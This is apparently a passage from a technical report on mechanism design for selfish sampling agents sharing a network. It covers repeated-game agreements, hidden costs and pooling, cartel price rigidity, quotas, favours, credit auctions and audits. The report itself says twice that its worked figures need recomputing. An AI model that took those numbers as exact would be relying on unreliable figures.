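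Splitting the savings equally wastes most of them, though it sounds fairer still. B has to sample so little that it becomes the agent most tempted to cheat.

All these totals are in units of age, so they treat a minute of freshness as equally valuable to both services. Suppose both services pay 15 cents per report, but A values a minute of freshness at $1.50 and B values it at 10 cents, perhaps because A has many more customers. Their sampling costs in units of age are then 0.1 and 1.5, as before. But each unit of A's cost is now worth 15 times as much money as a unit of B's, and the rates that minimise the total in money are 3.16 for A and 0.82 for B. A's cost falls to 1.89, while B's rises slightly above its selfish level, to 7.32, so B is now the agent that loses from the joint optimum. A designer therefore needs to know why an agent's sampling cost is low before deciding how much restraint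 to ask of it.

### Agents with unequal patience

Agents may also discount the future differently. With costs of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, the joint optimum holds if A's δ is at least 0.68 and B's is at least 0.26, so the agreement is much safer if the agent with the lower cost is also the more patient one.

When only one agent is too impatient, the designer can often raise that agent's rate alone. In the running example, where both costs are 1, suppose A's δ is 0.3 and B's is 0.9. Raising A's agreed rate from 1 to 1.06 is enough to keep A cooperating, and it increases the total cost by less than 0.01.

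*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that two players with unequal patience can also both gain by trading payoffs over time, with the impatient player getting the better terms first. Suppose A's δ is 0.6 and B's is 0.95, again with costs of 1. Instead of sampling at 1 throughout, they could agree on rates of 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B in the first round, then 0.97 for A and 1.03 for B in every later round. A gains 0.17 in the first round and loses 0.06 in each later round, a loss it values at only 0.09 in total. B loses 0.23 in the first round and then gains 0.06 per round, which it values at 1.09 in total.

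However, Lehrer and Pauzner also prove that many such trades can't be part of an equilibrium, no matter how patient the players are. The difficulty is that the impatient player collects first and pays later. If the later rates in the example were 0.95 for A and 1.05 for B, A would need a δ of 0.66 to keep paying, so it would take its good round and then cheat. (Chen and Takahashi have extended the analysis to more than two players, according to *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023).)

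Cartel models give similar results. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* shows that price-setting firms with different discount factors can collude if and only if their average discount factor passes a threshold. A patient firm can make up for an impatient one because it will accept a smaller share of the market. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a path on which the least patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to the others. Sampling agents have less room for such transfers because each agent's data go stale if it samples too little.

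People seem to find these trades without much help. In the experiments in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, even small differences in patience made coordination failures significantly rarer, because players had an obvious convention of giving the more impatient player the higher payoff first. The experiments used a coordination game, in which players are less tempted to cheat than they are in sampling.

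To use such a convention, a designer has to know which agent is less patient. If the agents are unsure how patient the others are, checking each δ against a fixed threshold may no longer be enough. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) studies the prisoner's dilemma under this uncertainty, where a player's behaviour can depend on their exact discount factor.

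## Fixing one rate when an agent's cost is hidden

The agreed rates in the previous section depend on every agent's sampling cost, which rivals often can't see. For example, a new traffic service might pay drivers very little for reports on a quiet day and three times as much in a storm, but its rivals see only how many reports it sends.

Hao and Duan's second model has one such newcomer, agent A, whose cost per update is randomly high or low in each round. Everyone knows the two values and their probabilities, but only A sees which one occurs. The other agents' costs are fixed and public. Hao and Duan assume that A's average cost is no higher than any other agent's, which they consider the harder case.

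Suppose agent A's cost is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, agent B's cost is 1, and μ = 1. A's average cost is then 1, so this is the running example with uncertainty about A's cost added.

| | A's rate, low cost | A's rate, high cost | B's rate | A's average cost | B's average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish equilibrium** | 2.32 | 1.34 | 1.68 | 4.16 | 4.36 | 8.53 |
| **One fixed rate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
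| **Joint optimum** | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 3.95 | 4.02 | 7.97 |

(As before, worked figures need recomputing before use.)

B has a single rate in every row because it can't respond to a cost it doesn't see.

### Posing as a low-cost agent

At the joint optimum, A samples at 1.16 when its cost is low and at 0.90 when it is high. In a round when A's cost is high, its total cost is 4.59 if it samples at 0.90 and 4.47 if it samples at 1.16, a saving of about 0.11. B sees a rate that the agreement allows, so it has no grounds to start a punishment.

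Patience doesn't help, because the threat of punishment only deters breaches that somebody can recognise. Posing also suits A almost perfectly here. If a high-cost A were free to choose any rate, it would pick 1.158, which is nearly the low-cost rate. If A poses whenever its cost is high, B's cost rises from 4.02 to 4.15 and the total from 7.97 to 8.04. (Over many rounds B could notice that A seems to have a low cost suspiciously often, which is the idea behind the quotas in the next section.)

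Posing isn't always worthwhile. The proof in Hao and Duan contains a simple test. Let h be the harm that one more update from A does to the other agents at the joint optimum. A high-cost A has no reason to pose if

√((high cost + h) × (low cost + h)) ≤ high cost

In the example h is 0.99, so the left side is 1.93 and the right side is 1.5. If we keep the average cost at 1 and move the two costs apart, a high-cost A stops gaining from posing as low-cost when the costs reach about 0.2 and 1.8. To pass as low-cost, it would then need so many updates, each at a high cost, that it does better to be honest.

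### One rate for both costs

Hao and Duan remove A's temptation to pretend its cost is different by asking it for the same rate in every round, which economists call *pooling*. They choose the rates that would be jointly optimal if A's cost were always at its average. In the example, both agents then sample at 1. Any other rate from A is a visible breach and sets off the grim trigger.

Pooling removes about 94 per cent of the avoidable loss because the ideal rates for the two costs, 1.16 and 0.90, are both close to 1, and small departures from an optimum add little loss.

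Enforcing the fixed rate takes much more patience, though. When A's cost is low, its total cost at the agreed rate is 3.50, and it could lower that to 3.00 by sampling at 2. It gains 0.50 from cheating and then loses 0.16 in an average later round, which gives a patience threshold of 0.75. When A's cost is high, it could gain only 0.04 and its threshold is 0.18. But A can wait for a cheap round before it cheats, so the higher threshold is the one that matters. With known equal costs it was 0.42. (B's own threshold here is 0.32.)

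Less patient agents need higher agreed rates. At δ = 0.5, the lowest rates that hold are about 1.21 for A and 1.04 for B, with a total cost of 8.06. Below a δ of about 0.44, no pair of fixed rates holds in the example, whereas with known costs even very impatient agents could sustain some restraint. A rate high enough to satisfy A in a low-cost round is wasteful in a high-cost one, so A saves too little on average to keep the agreement. Hao and Duan give formulas that are supposed to cover every discount factor, but for any positive δ below this level the formulas have no solution here.

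### What the guarantee is worth

For N agents with equal average costs, Hao and Duan prove that the group's cost under pooling is at most N/(N − 1) times the joint optimum. This bound is 2 for two agents, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. It falls as the group grows because only one agent samples at a rate that ignores its true cost.

The proof assumes that only one agent has a hidden cost, that everyone knows the odds of each possible cost, and that each round's cost is independent of the last. The agents must also be patient enough to keep to the fixed rate. Hao and Duan say they could extend the analysis to several hidden costs, but that the many combinations make it more complicated.

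Pooling usually does far better than the bound. In simulations with the costs used here and up to six agents, the loss from selfish sampling grows as the group gets larger, while the loss from pooling shrinks. By direct calculation, the total cost for six agents is 44 per cent above the optimum when they sample selfishly and 0.02 per cent above it when they pool.

For two agents, however, the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. Two agents with equal known costs lose at most a factor of 1.5 by sampling selfishly, so a mechanism that guarantees only a factor of 2 could be worse than no mechanism. This happens in the proof's worst case, where the network has unlimited capacity and the high cost is enormous but almost never occurs. The agents don't interfere with each other, so selfish sampling is already optimal. Pooling nevertheless holds A to a rate based on its average cost. The rare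 high-cost rounds dominate that average, so A samples far too little in the low-cost rounds.

The next table shows how well pooling performs as the gap between A's costs widens. A's average cost and B's cost are both 1 in every row. The last row is close to the worst case in the proof.

| A's cost per update | Capacity | Selfish total | Total with one fixed rate | Total at the joint optimum | δ needed for the fixed rate |
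|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5, even odds | 1 | 8.53 | 8.00 | 7.97 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 or 1.9, even odds | 1 | 9.19 | 8.00 | 7.89 | none is enough |
| 0.1 in nine rounds of ten, otherwise 9.1 | 1 | 9.27 | 8.00 | 7.54 | none is enough |
| 0.1 in nine rounds of ten, otherwise 9.1 | 100 | 3.23 | 4.04 | 3.23 | none is enough |

In the second row, pooling would still benefit the group, but A's average cost is 4.00 under the agreement and 3.99 in the selfish equilibrium, so A will not keep to the fixed rate, however patient it is. In the last row, the group's cost is 25 per cent higher with pooling than with no agreement.

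Luckily, posing doesn't pay in any of the last three rows, so pooling isn't needed there. With costs of 0.1 and 1.9, the designer can simply ask for the jointly optimal rates, 1.39 when A's cost is low and 0.84 when it is high, and A will comply honestly if δ is at least 0.81. It therefore makes sense to run the test for posing before considering a fixed rate at all. (In the third row A would be honest too, but it prefers the selfish equilibrium to the joint optimum, so it needs a higher rate for the reasons given in the previous section.)

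A designer who fixes a rate should treat it as a ceiling, because an agent that samples below it only makes the others' data fresher. In the third row, a high-cost A would choose to sample at 0.47 instead of 1, and the total cost would fall from 8.00 to 7.69.

### Why secrecy can hurt the agent that has it

One would expect A to profit from knowing something that B doesn't. Hao and Duan find that in the one-round game it can lose.

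If B could see A's cost, B would sample at 1.51 when that cost is high and at 1.84 when it is low. Since B can't see it, B samples at 1.68 in both cases. When A's cost is high, A therefore faces more interference, and its total cost is 5.01 instead of 4.88. When A's cost is low, A faces less interference, and its total cost is 3.32 instead of 3.38. On average, secrecy raises A's total cost by about 0.03 per round.

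The loss outweighs the gain because interference hurts A most when A samples slowly. A samples most slowly when its cost is high, and that is also when secrecy makes B send more. Hao and Duan prove that A always loses in high-cost rounds, and that it loses on average once high costs are common enough. In this example, A loses on average even if only one round in twenty has a high cost.

A can't solve the problem by announcing its cost, because B has no reason to believe the announcement. In selfish play, a low-cost A would claim that its cost is high to make B slow down. Under an agreement that sets rates according to cost, a high-cost A would instead claim that its cost is low so that it may sample faster.

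### Cartels that stick to one price

Firms that fix prices face the same difficulty. In a market where the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, a cartel wants its lowest-cost member to make each sale, at a high price. But if it lets low-cost members charge slightly less so that they win, a high-cost member can charge less too and take the sale.

*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) studies firms that each draw a new private cost every period and can see one another's prices. It distinguishes two kinds of cheating. An *off-schedule* deviation is a price that the agreement doesn't assign to any firm, whatever its cost. This is an open breach, which patient firms can deter by threatening a price war. An *on-schedule* deviation is a price that the agreement assigns to a firm with a different cost. To prevent it, the cartel must make the low price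 unattractive to high-cost firms, either by setting it very low or by following it with a price war even though nobody has openly cheated.

Both methods are expensive. Athey and colleagues show that a cartel can do no better than ordinary competition if its members' prices always rise with their costs, so that the cheapest producer always wins. Patient firms do best by sacrificing efficient production and all charging the most that customers will pay, whatever their costs. This holds if that price is high enough or if the distribution of costs meets a common technical condition, and only among schemes that treat all members alike. The result could explain the rigid prices that economists have observed in concentrated industries. For example, a European cartel of cartonboard producers kept its members' market shares stable and changed its common price only every six months.

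Varying costs also require firms to be more patient, much as they do sampling agents. When two firms have constant equal costs, they can sustain the cartel price if δ is at least 1/2. If each firm's cost instead varies uniformly between 0 and the highest price customers will pay, δ must be at least 6/7. A firm with a very low cost gains most from undercutting, while the future profits it puts at risk depend only on its average cost. For the same reason, sampling agents are most tempted to over-sample in rounds when their cost is low.

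Other models suggest that rigid agreements do best when there is little to gain from flexibility. In Hanazono and Yang's *Collusion, Fluctuating Demand, and Price Rigidity*, firms receive private signals about demand, and a rigid price is best if those signals are inaccurate. In Garrod's *Collusive Price Rigidity under Price-Matching Punishments*, unit costs switch between two levels, and the best prices stay fixed if the levels are close enough.

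### An escape clause for cheap rounds

Athey and colleagues find that a cartel whose members are too impatient to sustain the rigid price may do best with an "escape clause". A member with an unusually low cost can cut its price without being punished, but the cut has to be large enough that a high-cost member wouldn't want to copy it. The clause works if very low costs are rare, but if costs are spread evenly, members would use it too often and the cartel would lose too much profit.

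Sampling agents can use the same idea, although Hao and Duan don't consider it. Suppose B samples at 1.05, and A may choose a rate of 1 or 1.4. A low-cost A picks 1.4. A high-cost A slightly prefers 1, where its total cost is 4.55, compared with 4.56 at 1.4. The faster rate has to be well above the joint optimum of 1.16, because 1.16 is the rate a high-cost A would most like to copy.

With the escape clause, the total cost is 8.00, about the same as with a fixed rate, but the agreement holds if δ is at least about 0.45 instead of 0.75. A is much less tempted to break the agreement in low-cost rounds because it is already allowed to sample faster. B is worse off, with an average cost of 4.15 instead of 4.00. B must also be able to tell a rate of 1 from one of about 1.17, because a high-cost A would save 0.04 per round by sampling at the higher rate. For patient agents, the fixed rate is simpler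 and better for B. When δ is between 0.45 and 0.75, the escape clause looks like the better choice.

### Hidden costs that last

Everything so far depends on A drawing a new cost each round. But a service whose cost is low this week because it has many loyal volunteers will probably have a low cost next week too.

Suppose A's hidden cost is permanent. If it is 0.5, pooling at the fixed rate of 1 gives A a total cost of 3.50 per round, compared with 3.38 in the selfish equilibrium once B has learned A's cost. A will therefore break the agreement however patient it is. If A's cost is 1.5, it would keep to the agreement, because its total cost is 4.50 rather than 4.88. B would at least learn A's cost from a breach, and the two could then agree on separate rates as in the previous section.

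*Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004) extends the pricing model to costs that persist over time. If costs never change, a single rigid price is still best for patient firms, under the same technical condition on costs. A stick-and-carrot threat supports that price. After a breach, the firms share the market at a low price, and in each later period there is some chance that they return to the high one. But more persistent costs make the agreement harder to sustain, partly because they can leave the firms more unequal.

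When costs persist, firms also have a new reason to mislead one another, because today's price affects what rivals believe tomorrow. Athey and Bagwell point out that repeating the one-round equilibrium is then no longer an equilibrium, and this could undermine a punishment that relies on it. After a breach, a low-cost A might sample slowly for a round so that B takes it for a high-cost agent and slows down. In the example, A would lose 0.36 in that round and gain at most 0.14 in the next, so it wouldn't bluff. If the two possible costs were closer together, A would lose less by bluffing.

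Keeping a player's cost secret hurt that player in the one-round game, but lasting secrecy doesn't always do so. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) studies a patient player whose cost of effort is private and permanent. In this player's best equilibrium, the type with the second-lowest cost does strictly better than it would if everyone knew its cost.

### Bluffing to keep a rival off the band

An agent can also use private information that persists across rounds to drive others away. Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith (2007), in *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games*, consider a radio band with an owner and a newcomer that decides in each round whether to enter. If it enters, the owner can either leave half of the band free or spread its power over the whole band. The power the newcomer uses lowers its payoff, so it wants to enter only if the owner is likely to share.

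An owner prefers to spread if the newcomer's signal barely affects it, and to share if the signal interferes badly. The newcomer doesn't know which kind of owner it faces, because it can't measure how much interference it causes at the owner's receiver.

Suppose the owner's power is ten times the noise, and the newcomer's signal arrives at 60 per cent of the strength of the owner's. By the paper's formulas, the owner's data rate is 1.73 if both share, 1.17 if both spread, and 2.58 if the owner has the band to itself. In a single round, the owner would share. With two rounds, it can spread in the first and hope the newcomer concludes that the owner always spreads. If the newcomer then stays away, the owner gets 1.17 + 2.58 = 3.75, compared with 3.46 from sharing twice.

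In a longer game, a small doubt about the owner is enough to keep the newcomer out almost until the end. Suppose that in a single round the newcomer would stay out only if it thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that the owner always spreads, and that it puts the chance at 10 per cent. In the equilibrium that Adlakha and colleagues construct, it still stays out until three rounds are left, whether the game has ten rounds or a thousand, because if it entered earlier, even an owner that would rather share would spread to protect its reputation. If the newcomer knew that the owner would rather share, it would enter in every round and the owner would share every time.

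This can waste a lot of capacity when both could have used the band. The result assumes that the newcomer looks only one round ahead, while the owner cares about the whole game. A more patient newcomer might enter at a loss for a few rounds to find out whether the owner was bluffing.

Independent information about the owner makes bluffing less attractive. On a radio band, a planner could measure the interference at the owner's receiver and publish the result. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public news to the classic version of this game, in which a chain store fights off new competitors. News about what the store is really like erodes any reputation it builds, so even a very patient store may fail to keep every competitor out, however long the game. But news doesn't always end bluffing. Dilmé and Kolb also find that a store can sometimes still deter entry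 even when competitors initially think it unlikely to be tough.

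## Getting agents to reveal their costs without payments

Before building a scheme to get agents to reveal their costs, a designer should work out how much knowing those costs would help. In the previous section's main example, A's cost per update is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The total cost is 8.00 if A has one fixed rate and 7.97 if its rate follows its true cost. A scheme that reveals A's cost can therefore save at most 0.4 per cent, so the designer should keep the fixed rate in this case.

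The test doesn't take long. For two agents, Hao and Duan's conditions for the joint optimum with a hidden cost become

λ_A = √[(1 + λ_B/μ) / (c_A + 1/(λ_B μ))], once for each possible c_A

λ_B = √[(1 + average of λ_A/μ) / (c_B + average of 1/(λ_A μ))]

One can start with every rate at 1, apply the formulas in turn until the rates settle, and compare the total cost at those rates with the total at the best fixed rate.

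When one agent, A, has two possible costs, the saving is always small if A has a reason to lie. A high-cost A gains by posing as low-cost only if its updates do a lot of harm compared with what they cost to collect. That harm is the same whatever A's cost is, so the two ideal rates are then close together. Combining the test for posing with the cost formula shows that the faster rate is less than 1.62 times the slower one, and that the group's cost under the best fixed rate is less than 3 per cent above the joint optimum. This holds for any capacity and any number of other agents. In all the previous section's examples with larger savings, A would have told the truth anyway.

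(As before, worked figures need recomputing before use.)

Little changes when both agents' costs are hidden. If each agent's cost is either 0.5 or 1.5, a planner who knew both in every round would save about 1.1 per cent.

The information is worth far more when only one agent can use the network at a time, as on channels where overlapping transmissions destroy each other. Suppose two traffic services share such a channel, and for each, the value of sending a report in a given slot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Strict rotation gives each service an average value of 0.25 per slot. Giving each slot to the service whose report is more valuable would raise that by a third, to 0.33. Much of the research below deals with problems of this kind, and its results apply to sampling rates only with extra assumptions.

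### Quotas on claims

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with a vote between two people who may care strongly or weakly about the outcome. If they disagree, the decision should go to the one who cares more, but both will say they care strongly. With two decisions, the organiser can let each person claim to care strongly about only one of them. Each then has a reason to name the decision that matters more to them.

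One general scheme links many decisions of the same kind. An agent may report each type of preference only as often as expected from the known odds, and the planner treats every report as true. Townsend used a similar idea for risk-sharing in 1982, limiting how often someone could claim a bad year.

The planner could group ten of the sampling agents' rounds together. A's cost is low half the time on average, so A may claim a low cost in five of the ten. A samples at 1.16 when it claims a low cost and at 0.90 otherwise, while B stays at 1.01.

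| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's true cost** | high | low | low | high | low | high | low | low | high | low |
| **A's rate if it is as honest as possible** | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **A's rate if it poses in round 1** | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

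Posing in round 1 saves A 0.112, as it did without a quota. But A then runs out of fast rounds before round 8, where having to sample slowly loses it 0.375. Either way, A has five fast rounds and five slow ones, so its average age over the ten rounds is the same. Only its spending on updates changes, and a fast round adds least to that spending when the cost per update is low.

B can enforce this without knowing A's cost, because it only has to count fast rounds. A sixth fast round is an open breach and triggers the punishment.

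The quota also forces A to lie sometimes. In the table, A has six low-cost rounds and must treat the last one as high-cost. A has exactly five low-cost rounds only about a quarter of the time, and on average it samples at the wrong rate in 1.23 rounds out of ten. These errors cancel half of the 0.03 per round that knowing A's cost would save. With a hundred rounds and fifty fast ones, they cancel only 16 per cent of that saving.

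Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the loss disappears as the number of linked decisions grows. For any number of decisions, there is an equilibrium in which agents tell the truth as often as the quota allows. In the limit, every equilibrium gives the agents the payoffs the planner was aiming for, and no group of agents can gain by colluding. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness.)

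The theorem requires a target that can't be improved for one agent without harming another. It also requires each agent's preferences to be independent from one decision to the next. If agent A's cost stayed low for months, that assumption would fail, and A would run out of fast rounds while its cost was still low.

The theorem also assumes that agents see all their preferences before they report any. A sampling agent learns its costs one at a time, and if it discounts the future, it will want its fast rounds early. In the ten-round example, A finds honesty hardest when it has six rounds left, five of them fast, and its cost is high. It should take its one slow round now, but it will probably face another high-cost round later, so it is tempted to wait. A is honest in every such situation only if δ is at least about 0.97. The firm from the earlier section, with δ = 0.73 per year, would just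 meet this threshold if each round lasted a month.

The planner also has to know how likely an agent's cost is to be low. If A's cost is actually low in only three rounds of ten, a quota of five gives A two fast rounds too many. Each extra fast round loses the group about 0.15, and together the two cancel roughly everything a correct quota could save.

### Favours repaid later

Instead of a quota of claims fixed in advance, agents can keep a running account, in which whoever gives way now gets better terms later. Athey and Bagwell study this in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, using a cartel whose members draw new private costs every period. In the most profitable schemes, a high-cost firm leaves the market to a low-cost rival and can expect a larger market share in future. If there are only a few possible costs, firms that are patient enough can earn as much as if they knew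 each other's costs.

The firm that owes a favour can repay it by giving up sales in a period when the firms' costs are equal. This doesn't reduce the cartel's total profit, because production costs the same whichever firm does it.

Favours avoid the rigid price described in the previous section, which Athey and colleagues derived only for schemes that treat all firms alike. If a scheme can favour one firm over another, a firm can give up future sales in exchange for sales today, and the rigid price is no longer best. But firms must be able to see who charged what, so with three or more sampling agents, the provider would have to publish each agent's rate.

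Athey and Bagwell's paper on persistent costs also describes a simple two-period rotation. In odd periods, the firms announce their costs and the low-cost firm gets most of the market. In even periods, that firm's share is reduced just enough to deter a high-cost firm from claiming low costs in the odd period.

The sampling agents could copy this. In odd rounds, A samples at 1.16 if it claims a low cost and at 0.90 if it claims a high one. If A went fast, it samples at 0.97 in the next round while B samples at 1.03. If A went slow, it samples at 1.03 and B at 0.97. Going fast therefore raises A's average cost in the even round by 0.112, which cancels what a high-cost A would gain by claiming a low cost. This holds for δ close to 1, and a less patient A needs a larger adjustment. The rotation saves about 43 per cent of what knowing A's cost would save.

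### Why lasting cost differences weaken favours

Suppose A's cost never changes. After a fast round, A has to slow down while its cost is still low, and after a slow round it speeds up while its cost is still high, so the even rounds undo gains made in the odd ones. The adjustment also has to be about a third larger, because A loses less from sampling slowly when its cost is high than when it is average. Together, these effects reduce the gain from 43 per cent of the possible saving to about 8 per cent.

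Firms also wait longer for their costs to be equal when those costs change rarely. Suppose two firms each have a high or a low cost, and one currently has the lower cost. If each redraws its cost every period with even odds, they wait two periods on average for their costs to be equal. If each firm's cost has only a 5 per cent chance of changing each period, they wait ten or eleven. A high-cost firm then has less reason to give way, because a later repayment is worth less to it.

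Athey and Bagwell show that a cartel whose members each have one of two possible costs can still reach the ideal outcome if they are patient relative to how long cost differences last. If the differences last too long relative to the firms' patience, the best scheme returns to a rigid price and stable market shares. A designer should therefore check how often costs change before choosing a scheme based on favours. Favours work well when weather doubles a driver's cost of reporting for a day, but not when an agent's costs stay low because it has a loyal base of volunteers.

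A planner can keep more exact accounts by tracking each agent's *promised utility*, the total future benefit the agent can expect. The planner lowers the promise of an agent that claims the resource today and raises the promise of one that gives way. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) reviews this approach. Tracking promised utility makes honesty exactly optimal, while most credit schemes make it only approximately optimal, and it usually approaches the best outcome faster. However, the promises must stay consistent from one round to the next, and calculating them requires the full probability distribution of every agent's values.

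### Credits with no cash value

A credit system is easier to run. Each agent gets a fixed budget of credits at the start and spends them to claim the resource. Credits have no other use, so the only downside of spending one now is having fewer later. Agents therefore have a reason to save them for the rounds when they need the resource most.

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer published two papers on credits in 2021, with different aims. The first converts any auction that works with money into one that works with credits. According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), the planner estimates how much each user would spend over the whole series of auctions and hands out about that much in credits. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer bound how much efficiency the group loses compared with the original auction with money, and this loss vanishes as the number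 of rounds grows. But *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) objects that the resulting schemes are complex and that the planner must know exactly how every user's values are distributed.

The second paper looks at what one agent can secure for itself rather than the group's total, since without money there is no common unit in which to compare agents. If an agent's *fair share* is a quarter, for example, its *ideal utility* is what it would get from having the quarter of all rounds that it values most. In repeated auctions with credits, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, an agent can get at least half of its ideal utility whatever the others do, even if they conspire against it.

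A later argument gives a simpler explanation of where the half comes from. The agents receive one credit per round in total, and each round has a minimum price of two credits. The other agents therefore have enough credits to block at most half the rounds, which leaves an agent about half of its favourite rounds.

### A simple equilibrium

The guarantee of one half does not determine what happens when everyone plays sensibly. One simple scheme without credits gives each contested round to the claimant that has won least so far relative to its share. Even with two agents, this scheme has no equilibrium in which each agent makes a claim whenever its value for the resource is above some fixed level.

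Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, designed a scheme that does have one. It works like this for two services with equal shares of a channel:

1. Each service gets tokens for about half the slots.
2. In every slot, each may spend one token to claim the slot. It loses the token whether or not it wins.
3. If one service claims the slot, it gets it. If both do, a coin decides. If neither does, the slot stays empty.

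Each service does best by claiming the half of the slots it values most. It faces no rival claim on half of those slots and wins half of the others on a coin toss, so it wins three quarters of its claims and gets 75 per cent of its ideal utility. The other service can't push it below that by behaving badly, because that service's tokens are limited too. With unequal shares, the coin favours the service with the smaller share.

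In this equilibrium, each agent gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of its ideal utility, however many agents there are. Lin and colleagues show that no scheme can guarantee every agent more than this. If the others collude, an agent that keeps to the same strategy still gets half of its ideal utility. The planner needs to know only the shares.

These figures apply to long games. Budgets have to be larger than the shares suggest to make it unlikely that an honest agent runs out early. With equal shares, the paper's formula adds 29 per cent to each service's 500 tokens when there are 1,000 slots, and 4 per cent to the budget when there are 100,000.

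### The 1.283 bound

Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, gets a stronger guarantee from a first-price auction. In each round the highest bidder wins, and the mechanism destroys the credits the winner bid while the losers keep theirs.

The bound holds for every equilibrium in the long run. No allocation of the item can give every agent more than 1.283 times its equilibrium utility. Some agents could still gain more than 28.3 per cent under another allocation, but not all of them could. The price of anarchy used earlier in the report instead compares the agents' total costs.

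The bound depends on a minimum payoff that each agent can guarantee itself. For n agents with equal budgets, this minimum is what the agent would get by sharing the item efficiently with n − 1 copies of itself. The table compares this with the other schemes for the two services whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

| | Average value per slot for each service |
|---|---|
| **Strict rotation** | 0.25 |
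| **Tokens and a coin (Lin and colleagues)** | 0.28 |
| **Guaranteed floor (Csóka)** | 0.33 |
| **Every slot to the service that values it more** | 0.33 |
| **Ideal utility** | 0.375 |

Csóka's auction therefore does as well as possible in this example, but agents need a harder strategy. Under Lin and colleagues' scheme, a service only has to recognise its better slots. To secure the floor in Csóka's auction, it has to adjust its bids to its current share of the remaining credits, the number of rounds left and the distribution of its own values. It doesn't need to know anything about the others' values, and neither does the planner.

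### Updates that several agents can use

An update that refreshes several agents' data at once needs different rules, because each agent would like the others to spend their credits on it. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider a planner that can provide such a shared good in only a limited number of rounds and can exclude agents from using it. Agents report how much they want the good and split the credits charged for it.

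The benchmark is the *core*, the set of outcomes in which no group of agents could make every member better off by taking its own share of the rounds and choosing when to use them. In the equilibrium that Onyeze and colleagues study, agents scale their reports so that their credits last to the end. With n agents, no group could improve every member's utility by more than a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, apart from an amount that vanishes in long games. This factor is 1.5 for two agents and 2.93 for ten.

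The planner doesn't need to know the value distribution, and agents' values may be correlated with one another. But other equilibria can exist. If the others spend their credits too fast, an agent may do best to spend fast too, since it will soon have nobody to share with.

Sensors that send too few updates because they all watch the same process could use such a scheme to share the cost of updates. The scheme would need a way to exclude a sensor's owner from the shared data, which may be impossible if all the sensors feed one public map.

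*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) describes a related scheme for several items offered at the same time. Buyers divide a fixed budget of credits among the items, a lottery then allocates them, and the guarantee holds at every equilibrium. Services could similarly divide credits among the hours of the coming day, putting more on the rush hour than on the night.

### Occasional audits

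Planners often use an agent's past behaviour to estimate how likely it is to have high or low costs, but Dai and colleagues point out that a strategic agent can manipulate those records. For example, a traffic service that expects a quota would claim low costs for a few months beforehand. Their scheme doesn't require the planner to know these odds in advance. Instead, the planner pays for an occasional check, such as an inspection of what a service paid its drivers.

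The model has K agents and one item per round. Each agent reports a value between 0 and 1, and the highest report wins. The planner can then audit the winner to learn its true value, but can't take the item back. An agent caught exaggerating can't win any later items.

In the simplest version, the planner audits each winner with the same probability p. In every equilibrium, the group's total loss compared with perfect information is at most K(K − 1)/p, but the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Many of the early audits are wasted, because an agent then has so much to lose that even a small chance of an audit would deter it.

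Their main scheme, AdaAudit, therefore starts with rare audits and makes them more frequent as the end approaches. It also audits agents more often if they seldom win, since they have less to lose. In the last few rounds no threat is strong enough to deter lying, so an agent may lie, win once and then be excluded. Each agent can do this only once, so the damage stays small.

To set the audit probabilities, the planner has to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest. Agents could try to distort these estimates, so AdaAudit lets any agent object to them. If the planner overestimates how often an agent would win, it will audit that agent too rarely, and the others will object. If the estimate is too low, the agent itself will object to the extra audits.

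Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which K agents lose at most K² in total, however long the game lasts. With two agents, the group loses at most the value of four items. The number of audits grows only with K³ times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

For two agents that each win half the time and always value the item at 0.5 or more, the formula gives these figures if the planner's estimates are right:

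| Rounds | Audits under AdaAudit | Audits at a fixed probability with the same limit on losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 280 | 500 |
| 10,000 | about 470 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | about 650 | 50,000 |

The scheme is therefore attractive mainly for long games. It also assumes that at least one agent always values the item above a known minimum, that each agent's values are independent across rounds, and that the agents know one another's odds even though the planner doesn't. Dai and colleagues extend the results to audits that contain random errors or that agents can partly distort. The guarantee covers only one equilibrium, whereas the simple version's covers all of them.

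The sampling game has no known last round, so a fixed audit probability should work well. Suppose A samples at 1.16 or 0.90 according to its claimed cost, and a failed audit permanently restores the selfish equilibrium. A gains 0.112 from a lie, and the punishment lowers its payoff by about 0.22 in an average later round. The planner then has to audit only about 6 per cent of A's fast rounds at δ = 0.9, but about a third at δ = 0.6.

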